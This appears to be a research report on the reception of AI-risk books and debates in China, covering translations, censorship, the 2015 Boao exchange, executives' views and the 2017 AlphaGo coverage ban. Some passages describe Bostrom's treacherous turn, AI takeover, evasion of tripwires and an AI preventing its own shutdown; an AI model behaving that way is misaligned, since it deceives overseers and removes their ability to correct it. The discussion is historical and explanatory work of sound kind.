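A system far enough ahead of others would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Its makers might have had no warning, because a system with harmful goals has reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good goals, and critics reasonably complain that this leaves a system almost no way to show that its goals are good. Bostrom's supporters answer that researchers may learn to inspect its workings directly.

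Much of the rest of the book is about control. Engineers could isolate a system or install tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious, but Bostrom regards such measures as temporary, since a cleverer system may get round them. He puts more hope in giving a system the right motives, which is difficult because nobody knows how to write human values in a form that a machine will follow as intended.

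The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, quoted praise for *Superintelligence* from Bill Gates, who "highly" recommended it, and Elon Musk, who wanted people to be "super careful with AI". It also quoted Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the British astronomer Martin Rees. Gates mentioned the book again at the Boao Forum in China in March 2015, which gave it valuable publicity there. The subtitle of CITIC's edition, 路线图、危险性与应对策略, means "roadmap, dangers and coping strategies". The Chinese word for "roadmap", which replaces Bostrom's "paths", is one that officials and companies use for their plans, and the full subtitle sounds a little like that of a manual.

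Chinese reviews of *Superintelligence* are much harder to find than reviews of Harari, and the signs of its influence are mostly indirect. William Wang did not discuss Bostrom in his rebuttal of Urban. Miles Brundage, an American researcher who reviewed the English edition in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, complained that people constantly misdescribed the ideas of Bostrom and his endorsers, so the problem was not limited to China. A better sign of the book's influence is that CITIC bought another book on the subject, Shanahan's short guide. The state newspaper China Daily welcomed the guide's timing in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016), which described the possible threats from superhuman machines and reported that the domestic technology industry was "hotly" discussing such ideas.

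### Harari in Beijing

*Homo Deus* reached far more people. In May 2017 it led the Chinese non-fiction list, and Harari's earlier *Sapiens* was third, according to the historian Laura De Giorgi in *Leggere il futuro nella Cina di oggi* ("Reading the Future in Today's China"). She cites Harari's figure of 2.5 million copies of the two books printed for China. China Daily's *In a tech world* (2017) compared his 2016 Beijing lecture, with its audience in the thousands, to a concert. Investors invited him to a technology forum in Xiamen, and journalists wrote of a "Harari fever" (赫拉利热).

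Harari's main worry differs from Bostrom's. He argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness, and that once unconscious algorithms do most things better than people, the economy and the state may no longer need most people. But *Homo Deus* also repeats Bostrom's warning, with an AI that is asked to calculate pi and wipes out humanity to get more computing power. This short passage probably brought the idea to many more Chinese readers than *Superintelligence* did.

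Harari spoke in Beijing again on 6 July 2017. Thirteen days later the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) printed an exchange about the talk in a report on its public lecture series, and headed it with the claim that Harari's prediction contained a paradox. Liu Dingyi, an engineer, had asked about the prediction, which he summarised as saying that organic humans would gradually come to an end and that people alive today would see inorganic ones move to Mars.

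Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan University, agreed with Harari that existing machines have intelligence without consciousness. But he argued that inorganic beings could end organic ones only if they were conscious, and that Harari had therefore contradicted himself. This objection reflects the familiar confusion over 强人工智能, since Harari argues in *Homo Deus* that unconscious machines could displace people. Yu's other argument, that people decide what to build, was stronger. Yu thought a creative minority would always make the rules for algorithms, and he trusted future generations not to let their own inventions destroy them, though Bostrom would reply that they might do so by mistake.

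Other speakers on the same page were less calm. The historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan said that merging humans with machines might just be a gentle way of eliminating humans. The computer scientist Wei Hui listed loss of control among AI's risks, although he mainly meant drones, driverless cars and hackers. The State Council released its AI plan the next day, so a newspaper under the Party's Shanghai committee had let scholars argue about the end of humanity before the cabinet published anything on AI's dangers.

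De Giorgi found that newspapers toned down Harari's pessimism. The *Beijing News* gave him much of its book supplement on 13 May 2017, but the Chinese historian who spoke with him, Sun Yue, was mainly interested in whether the traditional idea of unity between heaven and humanity could answer the challenges ahead. In October, People's Daily Online asked Harari about the leading role China might play. A commentary in the business magazine *Caixin* dwelt on his gloom, recommended "Chinese wisdom" and ended with a quotation from Xi Jinping. According to the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*, many readers thought the book closer to science fiction than to science.

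Official cues explain only part of this. The *Beijing News* supplement came out two months before the State Council's plan, so its editors chose a hopeful angle before the cabinet appealed to the media. Patriotic interest in a foreign celebrity's view of China would be enough to explain that choice. The coverage also kept some of Harari's more troubling predictions. *In a tech world* (Wang Kaihao, 2017), the China Daily interview, includes his description of sensors inside the body that would identify people's desires better than they could themselves, and his view that nobody could be certain emotional intelligence or art would stay beyond AI's reach.

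### Tegmark, Russell and the translators' worries

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* was the bluntest of the other books. It argues, in the words of its publisher, Macmillan, that a machine with human-level intelligence would have "survival drives much like our own". *Life 3.0*, by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, leaves the outcome more open. It begins with a secret team that uses its AI to earn money, build a media empire and take over the world, then describes a dozen possible futures, some with happy humans and some with no humans.

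Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave Chinese readers a proposed solution. He wants machines to be unsure what people want, and shows that this gives them a reason not to resist being switched off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the owner decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the owner stops only bad plans, so the robot has reason to wait. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows what the owner wants, and shrinks if the owner often judges badly.

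In 2020 contributors to the forum LessWrong discussed a Chinese edition in a thread titled *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*. One passed on a warning from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that a clumsy first translation could leave people with lasting misconceptions and that the government might censor the subject. A common rendering of "existential risk", 生存危机, which the translator of Yudkowsky's paper had used, also looks very like 生化危机, the Chinese name of the video game series *Resident Evil*. Another contributor attributed the lack of a translation to the book market, where translations appear when a local publisher thinks they will sell and buys the rights.

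CITIC published *Human Compatible* that autumn, about a year after the English original. Volunteers had some part in this. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a growing group of people working on China with supporting the translation of Russell's book and of *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest danger humanity faces this century. The fear of censorship was reasonable, but censors did not keep either book off sale.

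### Cuts

An edition can be sold with text removed, and the clearest case among these ten is *21 Lessons*. CITIC presented it as a book about present challenges such as AI and climate change, according to Mei (2018), *Playlist*, in China Daily. Cheng Li (2020), in *Retórica de la censura editorial*, made a case study of this edition's censorship. Li writes that the author, translator, editor or an official may make the cuts, and that censors also add, move and replace text. Li lists the usual taboos as criticism of Chinese leaders, dissidents, Taiwan, Tibet, Tiananmen and sex, along with whatever else the authorities find inconvenient at the time. *21 Lessons* was riskier than *Superintelligence* on those grounds because Harari discusses living politicians and how data could strengthen dictators.

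The editors left in some awkward material. *《今日简史》读书笔记*, a reader's notes on the review site Douban, include the statement that governments which control the media stop citizens from seeing the truth. The same reader apparently wondered whether Xi's slogan of a "community with a shared future for mankind" might fill the gap left by disillusion with liberalism. In 2019 Harari acknowledged that he had also let his Russian publisher replace a passage on Vladimir Putin's falsehoods about Crimea with one on Donald Trump's falsehoods.

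Other translations have cuts on the same subjects. Deutsche Welle's *斯诺登:我的自传中文版遭遇中国审查* (2019) reported that when Edward Snowden's memoir appeared in China that year, he posted pages that were missing passages on civil liberties, authoritarian societies and China. Quartz's *Edward Snowden calls out Chinese censorship of his book* adds that he considered this a breach of contract. In 2023, *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, summarised by the anti-censorship project Lantern, compared one chapter of an introduction to Chinese literature with its translation. The translation lacked five paragraphs and 31 sentences, on subjects including Mao, Tiananmen, the Cultural Revolution and book censorship.

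None of these known cuts concerns machines escaping control. That is only weak evidence that editors left the subject alone, because nobody appears to have published a line-by-line comparison of the Chinese Bostrom, Barrat, Tegmark or Russell with the originals. A comparison could start with the political passages. Tegmark describes a future in which a surveillance state prevents superintelligence by freezing research, and names it after Orwell's *1984*. Russell has a section on automated surveillance and blackmail. In *Homo Deus*, Harari dismisses Chinese leaders' interest in Confucianism as mostly a façade and describes an ideological vacuum in China. Cuts to such passages would fit the pattern found elsewhere. Cuts to Bostrom's chapters on takeover would be harder to explain, and would suggest that someone considered the subject itself dangerous.

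## Musk and Gates at Boao, and Chinese executives' replies, 2015–2019

Gates recommended Bostrom's book to a Chinese audience over breakfast at the Boao Forum for Asia on 29 March 2015. The forum, which the Chinese government backs, is a yearly conference of politicians and business leaders on the island of Hainan. Xi Jinping had given the keynote speech the day before. At the breakfast, Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, questioned Gates and Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, about their companies, government and AI.

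Li raised the danger himself, reminding Musk that he had compared work on AI to summoning a demon. He then quoted Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, who had said that worrying about AI's dark side was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk called this a radically inaccurate analogy and said a superintelligence would race past the human level to something people could not imagine. He preferred a comparison with nuclear research. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published by the Cambridge research centre CSER, quotes him as saying that releasing the energy is easy but "containing that energy safely is very difficult". Musk wanted far more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI, because the result could be the equivalent of a nuclear meltdown. He added that he was not against AI but would accept slower progress.

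Li then asked Gates whether he and Musk disagreed, and Gates did not think so. According to 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), Gates said evolution has given people a general learning algorithm, but it runs on a slow computer with little memory, people can share what they know only by talking, and every baby starts again from nothing. Nobody had yet written such an algorithm in software, but once somebody did, he expected a superhuman machine almost immediately, because it could read the whole internet. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, was pleased that Gates had also praised the Future of Life Institute's new grants for safety research, which Musk was funding. Gates asked how people who dismissed the danger could not see "what a huge challenge this is".

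Li did not argue with Musk or Gates, so the audience heard two of the world's most admired businessmen explain at length why they were worried, and the only counterargument was one second-hand remark.

The state-run China Daily covered the exchange on its website that evening. Liu (2015), in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, kept Musk's warning that AI could "even bring disaster" and his wish to go slowly. The quotations seem to have been translated into Chinese and back into English. Musk's point that superintelligence would be beyond imagination became "I'm not saying it is beyond human imagination", and nuclear research became "the arms". Liu gave the full title of Bostrom's book, but turned Gates's account of the learning algorithm into a barely intelligible sentence and credited it to Musk. Readers could learn from the article that Musk feared a disaster, but not why. Haste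 is a better explanation than censorship, because an editor who wanted to weaken the warning would have cut the mention of disaster first.

In September 2015 the World Economic Forum held an hour-long panel in Dalian on what would happen if machine intelligence moved beyond its creators' control. The panel was part of the summer meeting that the Forum holds in China with the government's support, and Premier Li Keqiang spoke at the meeting the next day. According to the programme of the World Economic Forum's *What If* (2015), the organisers broadcast the session live on the web with interpretation into Mandarin. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, but nobody from China, so the session is better evidence of what the hosts would allow on stage than of Chinese opinion. By June 2017 the summer meeting's AI session, *Artificial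 Intelligence Unleashed*, was about filter algorithms, bias and diversity. The State Council published its AI plan three weeks later, so the plan cannot explain the change of subject.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Ng had taught at Stanford and helped start Google's deep-learning project before Baidu hired him in May 2014 to run its research. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on his new laboratory and a development office in Silicon Valley. He made the Mars comparison in late February 2015, in an interview still available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he could not work productively on something so distant. He thought job losses were the bigger worry.

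Ng also had technical reasons. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in some very different way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. That September he told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that almost all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to match an input with the right output, such as an email with the label "spam". Programs that discovered things from unlabelled data were still rudimentary.

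Ng and Gates were closer on this point than Li's question suggested, since both believed that nobody had yet found the algorithm that would let a machine learn as people do. But Gates expected machines to go from human-level to superhuman almost immediately after that discovery, which would mean people had to prepare beforehand. Ng's comparison implies a slower and more visible change, since a colony on Mars would fill up gradually and in full view.

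A contributor to the forum LessWrong complained in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") that Ng had illustrated his point with a problem on which early work is obviously pointless. Whether early work on AI safety is pointless depends on how long the research takes and when advanced AI arrives. If the research would take thirty years and advanced AI might arrive in 2040, the median guess in the survey that Urban used, researchers should have started in 2010. If it will arrive in 2315, they can wait. Nobody knew either number in 2015, so Ng needed good reasons to be confident in the late date, and the limits of supervised learning were not enough. Russell made a similar point in slides that the Future of Life Institute published. He agreed that few researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but said that breakthroughs are hard to predict and that a real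 chance in the medium term is reason enough to begin.

Ng softened his position slightly in March 2016. He told Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, that he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. He spent more of the talk on unemployment and suggested that governments might pay people a basic income or pay them to study.

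Kai-Fu Lee made the fullest version of this argument. He had run Google's China business before founding the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and the biography printed with his *We Are Here To Create* credits him with more than fifty million Weibo followers. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the New York Times printed on 24 June 2017, he wrote that machines might not surpass or control people "for hundreds of years, if ever", and that no known path led from existing tools to general AI. He thought the pressing danger was that AI would eliminate jobs, including those of bank tellers, telemarketers and even radiologists, without creating enough new ones. He expected most of the profit to go to the United States and China, which could tax their AI companies heavily and pay for a basic income conditional on training or voluntary work. Other countries might have to become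 economic dependents of whichever of the two supplied their software.

This is a serious argument about inequality, but it does not count against extreme risk, because a nearer problem does not reduce a later one. Lee's only evidence for "hundreds of years" was the absence of a known path.

Chinese media picked up the article within days. 环球网 (Huanqiu), the website of the *Global Times*, summarised it on 26 June. The summary included Lee's points about job losses and dependent countries but left out his proposal for high taxes and a basic income. Lee had doubted whether superhuman AI would ever arrive, but the summary stated more firmly that it would be centuries away if it did. In July the journal 科技导报 discussed Lee alongside Hawking and Musk. Musk had just told American governors that AI was the greatest threat to civilisation and asked governments to step in. The journal described opinion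 as polarised and used the label "AI threat theory". Most of the experts it then quoted were reassuring, including Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University, who thought strong AI was still a long way off.

Ng and Lee described the technology of their day correctly, but their estimates now look wrong. Lee told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that generative AI learns without supervision, by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and that this had forced it to build up an intelligence of its own inside a black box. Ng had called this kind of learning rudimentary nine years earlier. Gates was right that the internet would supply the material to learn from, but so far he has been wrong about the speed. Language models improved unevenly over several years and in public, which gave researchers more warning than he had expected.

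### Machines without desires

Ng's second reason in the 2015 interview was that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Lee made the same point in a speech at the University of Hong Kong, printed as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He said AlphaGo felt no joy when it beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, and was gone when Google shut it down. He thought AI would remain a tool for the foreseeable future because it has no wish to preserve its life.

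Speakers at Boao in March 2017 expressed similar views. Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president, was on a panel where the neuroscientist Lu Bai was asked whether AI was likely to replace people. He answered "absolutely not", because machines lack emotions and advanced cognition. Wang Xiaochuan, the head of the search company Sogou, joked that people are stupid but machines are more stupid. According to Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the panel considered the replacement of people by AI "impossible in reality in today's world". The forum's Chinese summary is more cautious, using the phrase 尚不能实现 ("cannot happen yet"). Zhang expected breakthroughs from combining digital and biological intelligence, and neither version records him dismissing the danger. An evening round table, *2045 请回答* (2017) ("2045, Please Answer"), also concluded that AI was unlikely to acquire self-awareness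 or emotions.

These arguments address the fear of a film robot that wakes up and hates its makers, but not the concerns of Bostrom or Russell. In an October 2019 article quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Russell wrote that the problem is precisely that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them and may supply the wrong ones. AlphaGo did not want to win in the way Ke Jie did, but it chose moves that led to winning. It could not stop Google from switching it off because its only possible actions were placing stones on a board. A system that could send messages, spend money and copy files might prevent a shutdown in order to finish its task. Lee was right about AlphaGo and the loan-scoring programs his firm invested in, since none of them planned actions in the wider world, but his argument becomes weaker as companies build systems that do.

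### People will adapt

Robin Li based his optimism about AI on history. In March 2017, before the annual session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body he belonged to, he told the Huanqiu reporter Zhang Yang (2017, *2017年两会前瞻*) that AI was a revolution but most people would not find it hard to adapt. They would enjoy its benefits gradually, without having to change their habits suddenly. He expected some occupations to disappear, as they had after steam power and electricity, and said the government should prepare for that.

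The steam engine is good evidence about how AI might affect employment but poor evidence about whether people can control it, because no steam engine ever evaded its operator's control. Li's ambitions for AI also made the comparison less apt. Chen (2018), in *Baidu's Robin Li*, reported that Li told an industry forum in August 2018 that AI need not look like people but that Baidu wanted to "make machines think like humans". Li admitted that this was far off.

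Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, went further than anyone else when he debated Musk on 29 August 2019 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference's hosts included central ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the Shanghai government. The newspaper Shanghai Daily published the full conversation, which Boreham and Ding introduced in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*.

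Musk said that people imagine AI as a clever human, but that they would understand it only about as well as a chimpanzee understands people. He said human speech would sound like whale song to a fast enough computer. Ma replied that he did not think AI was a threat and that people with "street smart" were never scared of it. Musk said this sounded like famous last words. Ma later said it was impossible for machines to control people, because science showed that humans could never create an animal smarter than themselves. Musk said he very much disagreed.

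Ma asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than they were, and Musk gave him chess and Go programs. Ma answered that only stupid people would race a car on foot, and that computers are clever while people, who learn from experience, are smart. With that reply he gave up his claim that this was impossible. If a car can outrun its makers and a program can outplay them, Ma needed a reason why machines could never surpass people at planning or persuasion, and the closest he came was "man have the heart". His better argument was that people make mistakes and learn to correct them. That would apply to most technologies, including most AI, but Bostrom worries about a first mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

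Musk argued carelessly as well. He said that computers would surpass people in every way, "guaranteed", unless civilisation ended first, and based this partly on how much video games had improved since *Pong*. He did not explain why superior machines would harm anyone, and said only that he hoped they would be nice. His remedy was to connect people's brains to computers, which was the business of his company Neuralink.

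TechCentral reported that the conversation went viral on social media. Nobody on stage steered Musk away from the subject, and a city newspaper run by a state-owned group printed his remarks about civilisation ending alongside his praise for Tesla's new Shanghai factory. BNN Bloomberg noted that the hosts benefited politically because, during a trade war with the United States, a famous American was lending credibility to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

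### Commercial interest and political caution

These executives had commercial reasons to be reassuring. Less than four weeks before the Boao breakfast, Li had proposed a national AI project called "China Brain" (Meng, 2015, *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*). Perez wrote in the South China Morning Post that Li compared it to the Apollo space programme and hoped for the military's support. Two years later, Li told Zhang Yang that the state's planning agency had asked Baidu to lead a national deep-learning laboratory, which he regarded as a response to his proposal. Public fear of AI would have been bad for these plans. Lee disclosed in his article that his firm had invested in a company that used AI to make loans. Musk's motives were mixed too. A columnist for Fortune (2017) found his alarm hard to reconcile with Tesla's dependence on machine learning.

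Political caution explains less. Executives who feared officials would have avoided discussing extinction near them, and would have avoided unemployment even more, because it is much likelier to cause protests. But Li raised extinction at a forum the government supported, and he, Ng and Lee all spoke openly about unemployment. Ng gave his interviews to American reporters while working in California, where his view was common among researchers. The LessWrong thread quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, saying that human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about its dangers but not yet act. Commercial interest did not make these men deny every harm either. Ma told an interviewer in 2017 that AI might lead to a third world war. But forecasts of mass unemployment advertise a product's power in a way that forecasts of losing control of it do not.

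Li's proposals also suggest that executives did not always wait for official cues. In March 2017 he asked the government to strengthen "guidance of ideas" (观念引导) so that industry and the public would embrace AI. Four months later the State Council asked the media to build a consensus in favour of AI's healthy development, though there is no evidence that Li's proposal caused the request. On ethics, the government spoke first. The State Council had already asked for ethical norms, and Xi had spoken of preventing potential risks, when Li addressed the political advisers on 10 March 2019. In that speech, reported in China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019), he called for government-led research and for norms to govern the "new relationship between machines and humans". Li did not mention machines escaping control in either proposal.

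### Since 2023

Gates and Musk have continued to warn about AI, though not consistently. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*, contrasted Musk's remark with Gates's assurance that "there's no threat". Almost three months later, Gates signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

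The Chinese executives have mostly talked about business. Li complained in November 2023 that companies were building too many competing models (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Although he had proposed "China Brain", he told an audience in Dubai in 2025 that "innovation can't be planned" (Fortune, 2025). Ma told employees of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in December 2024 that AI would bring changes beyond everyone's imagination over the next twenty years. Ng, who left Baidu in 2017, has kept his old view and argues that exaggerated talk of extinction helps big companies obtain rules that stifle competition.

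Zhang Yaqin has changed his position the most. He left Baidu in 2019 and now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He signed the same statement as Gates, and in 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Leaving Baidu may have freed him to speak, but Ng also left and did not change his mind. The technology advanced a great deal between Zhang's panel at Boao and his signing of the statement, which may also explain the change.

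## AlphaGo's victories and the 2017 ban on live coverage

Musk and Bostrom had asked Chinese audiences to imagine machines overtaking people, and AlphaGo gave them a small-scale example. The program, built by Google's London company DeepMind, played the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and Chinese websites streamed the games to tens of millions of people. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, a canal town near Shanghai. This time the authorities forbade Chinese media to cover the games live. Nobody has reported an official order against the Zhihu translation or the Boao breakfast, so the Wuzhen ban is the first case in this report in which officials clearly stepped in.

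In Go (围棋, *weiqi*), two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are more possible positions than atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow its search. One, trained on human games and improved through games against itself, proposed a few promising moves. The other estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position, and the program looked ahead mainly along sequences of moves that scored well. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia noted in a memo during the Seoul match that most experts had thought a program able to beat a top professional was about ten years away.

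### Seoul, March 2016

Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams and that a Weibo hashtag about the match had 200 million page views. It later put the Chinese online audience at 60 million. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee says more than 280 million Chinese people watched. He does not explain this figure in the excerpt that the Asia Society published, but adding up a separate audience for each of the five games would give roughly that total, and television would raise it further. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds any plausible readership for Tim Urban's essay or Bostrom's book.

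A Xinhua story published by China Daily, *After Go victory, challenges given to 'AlphaMahjong'* (2016), described the Chinese reaction as mixed. People first asked why the human player was not from China, where Go began. After AlphaGo's third win, Weibo users demanded that it take on mahjong, a tile game in which four players hide their hands from one another. Some wrote that mahjong depends on teamwork and on reading other players' faces, and asked whether a machine could do that. Xinhua also cited scientists who said that the element of chance in mahjong favours people. In a South China Morning Post article, one user said, in effect, that any ordinary older woman from Sichuan could easily beat AlphaGo.

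The joke's prediction was wrong. Hidden tiles make mahjong harder to calculate, but a program can estimate them from the other players' discards. In 2019 Suphx, a program from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, reached the top ranks of a Japanese mahjong site, where it could not see its opponents' faces.

Alice Yan reported in *Google's AlphaGo might have bested the world Go champ* that some users also used the victory to mock China's internet censorship. The state-run China Daily (2016) chose lighter material. It passed on a reader's idea for a poker machine that could recognise human gestures, and concluded that research must meet a realistic demand.

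The V2EX poster who recommended Urban's essay again after AlphaGo's win was frightened for humanity. Qian Jianlun, who taught Go to preschool children in Wuzhen, was frightened for the game. He told MIT Technology Review for *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* that he had felt a crisis coming in 2016 and feared that AI would finish off Go.

Ke Jie, who was 18, was openly confident. He had predicted that Lee Sedol would win 5–0 or 4–1. After Lee lost the first two games, Ke gave himself a 60 to 70 per cent chance of beating the program. He wrote on Weibo that AlphaGo might defeat Lee Sedol but could not defeat him. These remarks made him famous well beyond the Go world, and Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, lists them among the reasons his own match drew so much attention a year later.

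### Fourteen months of improvement

At the turn of the year, a mysterious player called Master began beating the world's best professionals online. On 4 January 2017 DeepMind revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. It had won 60 games, tied one and lost none. Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) reports that Ke Jie had lost to it three times. Gu Li, a former world champion, gave Ke a 10 per cent chance of winning even one game in Wuzhen.

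The Chinese public had also changed its mind. In April, the journal 科技导报 reported in *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017) ("AlphaGo Emerges from Seclusion as a New Human–Machine Match Approaches") that people now seemed to expect the machine to win, and that the public argument about AI had not stopped since the Seoul match.

AlphaGo's improvement between 2016 and 2017 bears on superintelligence more than its victory in Seoul does. Lee Sedol still won a game against it in 2016. After his own match in 2017, Ke Jie said that AlphaGo had played rather like a human the year before but now played like "a god of Go". Urban and Bostrom had argued that human ability is not a natural stopping point for a machine. In Go it was not, as AlphaGo reached and passed the level of the best human players in little more than a year.

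Go is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and measure exactly whether it has improved. It cannot practise running a company or persuading a voter in this way. It was also DeepMind's engineers who redesigned the program between the two matches. After the Seoul match, Google wrote that it was still a long way from a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

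### The order before Wuzhen

The Wuzhen summit ran from 23 to 27 May 2017. Google organised it with the Chinese Go Association and the sports bureau of Zhejiang province, in the hall where Chinese leaders hold the yearly World Internet Conference. Ke stood to win $1.5 million. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The game was less close than the score suggests, because AlphaGo picks the moves most likely to win, whatever the margin. The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy* (2017) makes this point, citing The Verge. Ke lost again on 25 and 27 May. DeepMind then retired the program, to the surprise of the American Go Association (2017).

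Chinese media had covered the match heavily in advance, the Agence France-Presse reporter Dan Martin wrote in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017). The order banning live coverage reached a streaming company in Shanghai on 19 May, only four days before the first game. A video editor there told Quartz that the company had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back.

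China Digital Times published a leaked text of the order, which International Business Times quotes at length. Under the order, the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception", including through written commentary, photographs, video and self-media accounts. Any site that had advertised a live stream had to withdraw it, and websites and apps could not send alerts or push notifications about the course of the games or the result.

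Nobody has identified the office that issued this text. China Digital Times warns that the wording of the directives it publishes may be inexact, because editors sometimes receive orders by word of mouth. It adds that the date may be that of the leak and that an order may apply only to one region or sector. Other evidence supports this leak. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had orally forbidden their organisations to broadcast the event live. One said his publication could not mention Google's name at all, while another said their outlet could name Google but not write about its products.

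Such differences help explain coverage that otherwise looks inconsistent. Joe McDonald of the Associated Press found that Chinese newspapers and websites reported Ke's first defeat only briefly, without mentioning Google, and that television ignored it, although Ke was a celebrity and scores of reporters had attended his press conference. Yet two mainland outlets that publish in English, Caixin and Sixth Tone, named Google that day. Many of their readers are foreigners who could have learned about Google's role elsewhere, so officials may have given these outlets looser instructions.

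Since the authorities block YouTube, where Google streamed the games, most people in mainland China had no legal way to watch. Bilibili and several other sites instead drew their own boards and placed each stone as the players did, without showing any pictures from Wuzhen. This was also live coverage on a strict reading of the leaked order, which banned even written commentary. Either the sites took a risk or their instructions were narrower than the leaked text. Freedom House mentioned the boards in its July bulletin and did not report that anyone had taken them down.

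Viewers complained openly about the ban. One Weibo user could not understand why a game held in China could not be shown in China. Another asked Martin's question, whether politics had become so dangerous that nobody could cover an event of such wide interest. After the third game, when Ke wept at the board, the most-liked comments were about him and about people in general. The blog HackerNoon translated several. One, with 27,368 likes, read, "You lost and you cried. The machine won, but it didn't smile." Another, with 11,635, called the result both a failure and a success of mankind, because people had built the winner. A third repeated a teacher's remark that people invented cars without expecting to outrun them, an argument Jack Ma would use against Musk two years later.

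### Google, pride or fear of AI

Officials gave no reason for the ban. The State Council Information Office, which handles the government's public communications, did not answer Quartz, and Google did not comment.

The quarrel with Google fits the evidence best. The company had closed its mainland search engine in 2010 after a dispute over hacking and censorship, and by 2017 it wanted to return. Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) describes AlphaGo's win as helping Google woo Beijing, and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, watched in person. A live national broadcast would have advertised Google by showing its logo for hours. Only this explanation accounts for the instructions about naming Google and its products. It also explains the drawn boards, which let viewers follow every move without seeing the logo.

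If officials wanted to keep Google out of sight, it is odd that they let it hold the summit in a hall so closely tied to the government. On 24 May Schmidt discussed AI on stage with Zhou Jiangong, the head of the financial news group Yicai, according to Google (2017). Most likely, different officials made the two decisions. Sports officials wanted the match, and the propaganda and internet authorities, who control the media, had no reason to help its sponsor. That would also explain why the order arrived after a streaming company had sent its staff.

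National pride is the other common explanation for the ban. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) describes the ban as Beijing's usual way of hiding a champion's humiliation. Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University's Shanghai campus, told the New York Times that Google's success threatened the "specialness" of Chinese culture. Caixin's *Man Falls to Machine in First Game of Champion Match at Go* (2017) cites David Moser, an academic in Beijing, as saying that Chinese people regard Go as part of their heritage and soft power. Chinese sites had been free to stream a Korean player's defeat in 2016, which supports this explanation. So does the rule against push notifications, which kept news of a loss off people's phones.

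The contrast between 2016 and 2017 is weak evidence that officials banned live coverage to avoid humiliation. The loser in 2017 was Chinese, but Google was also staging the event in China for the first time, and either change could explain the ban. Officials worried about humiliation could more simply have refused the match, since hardly anyone expected Ke to win. They also let newspapers print the result.

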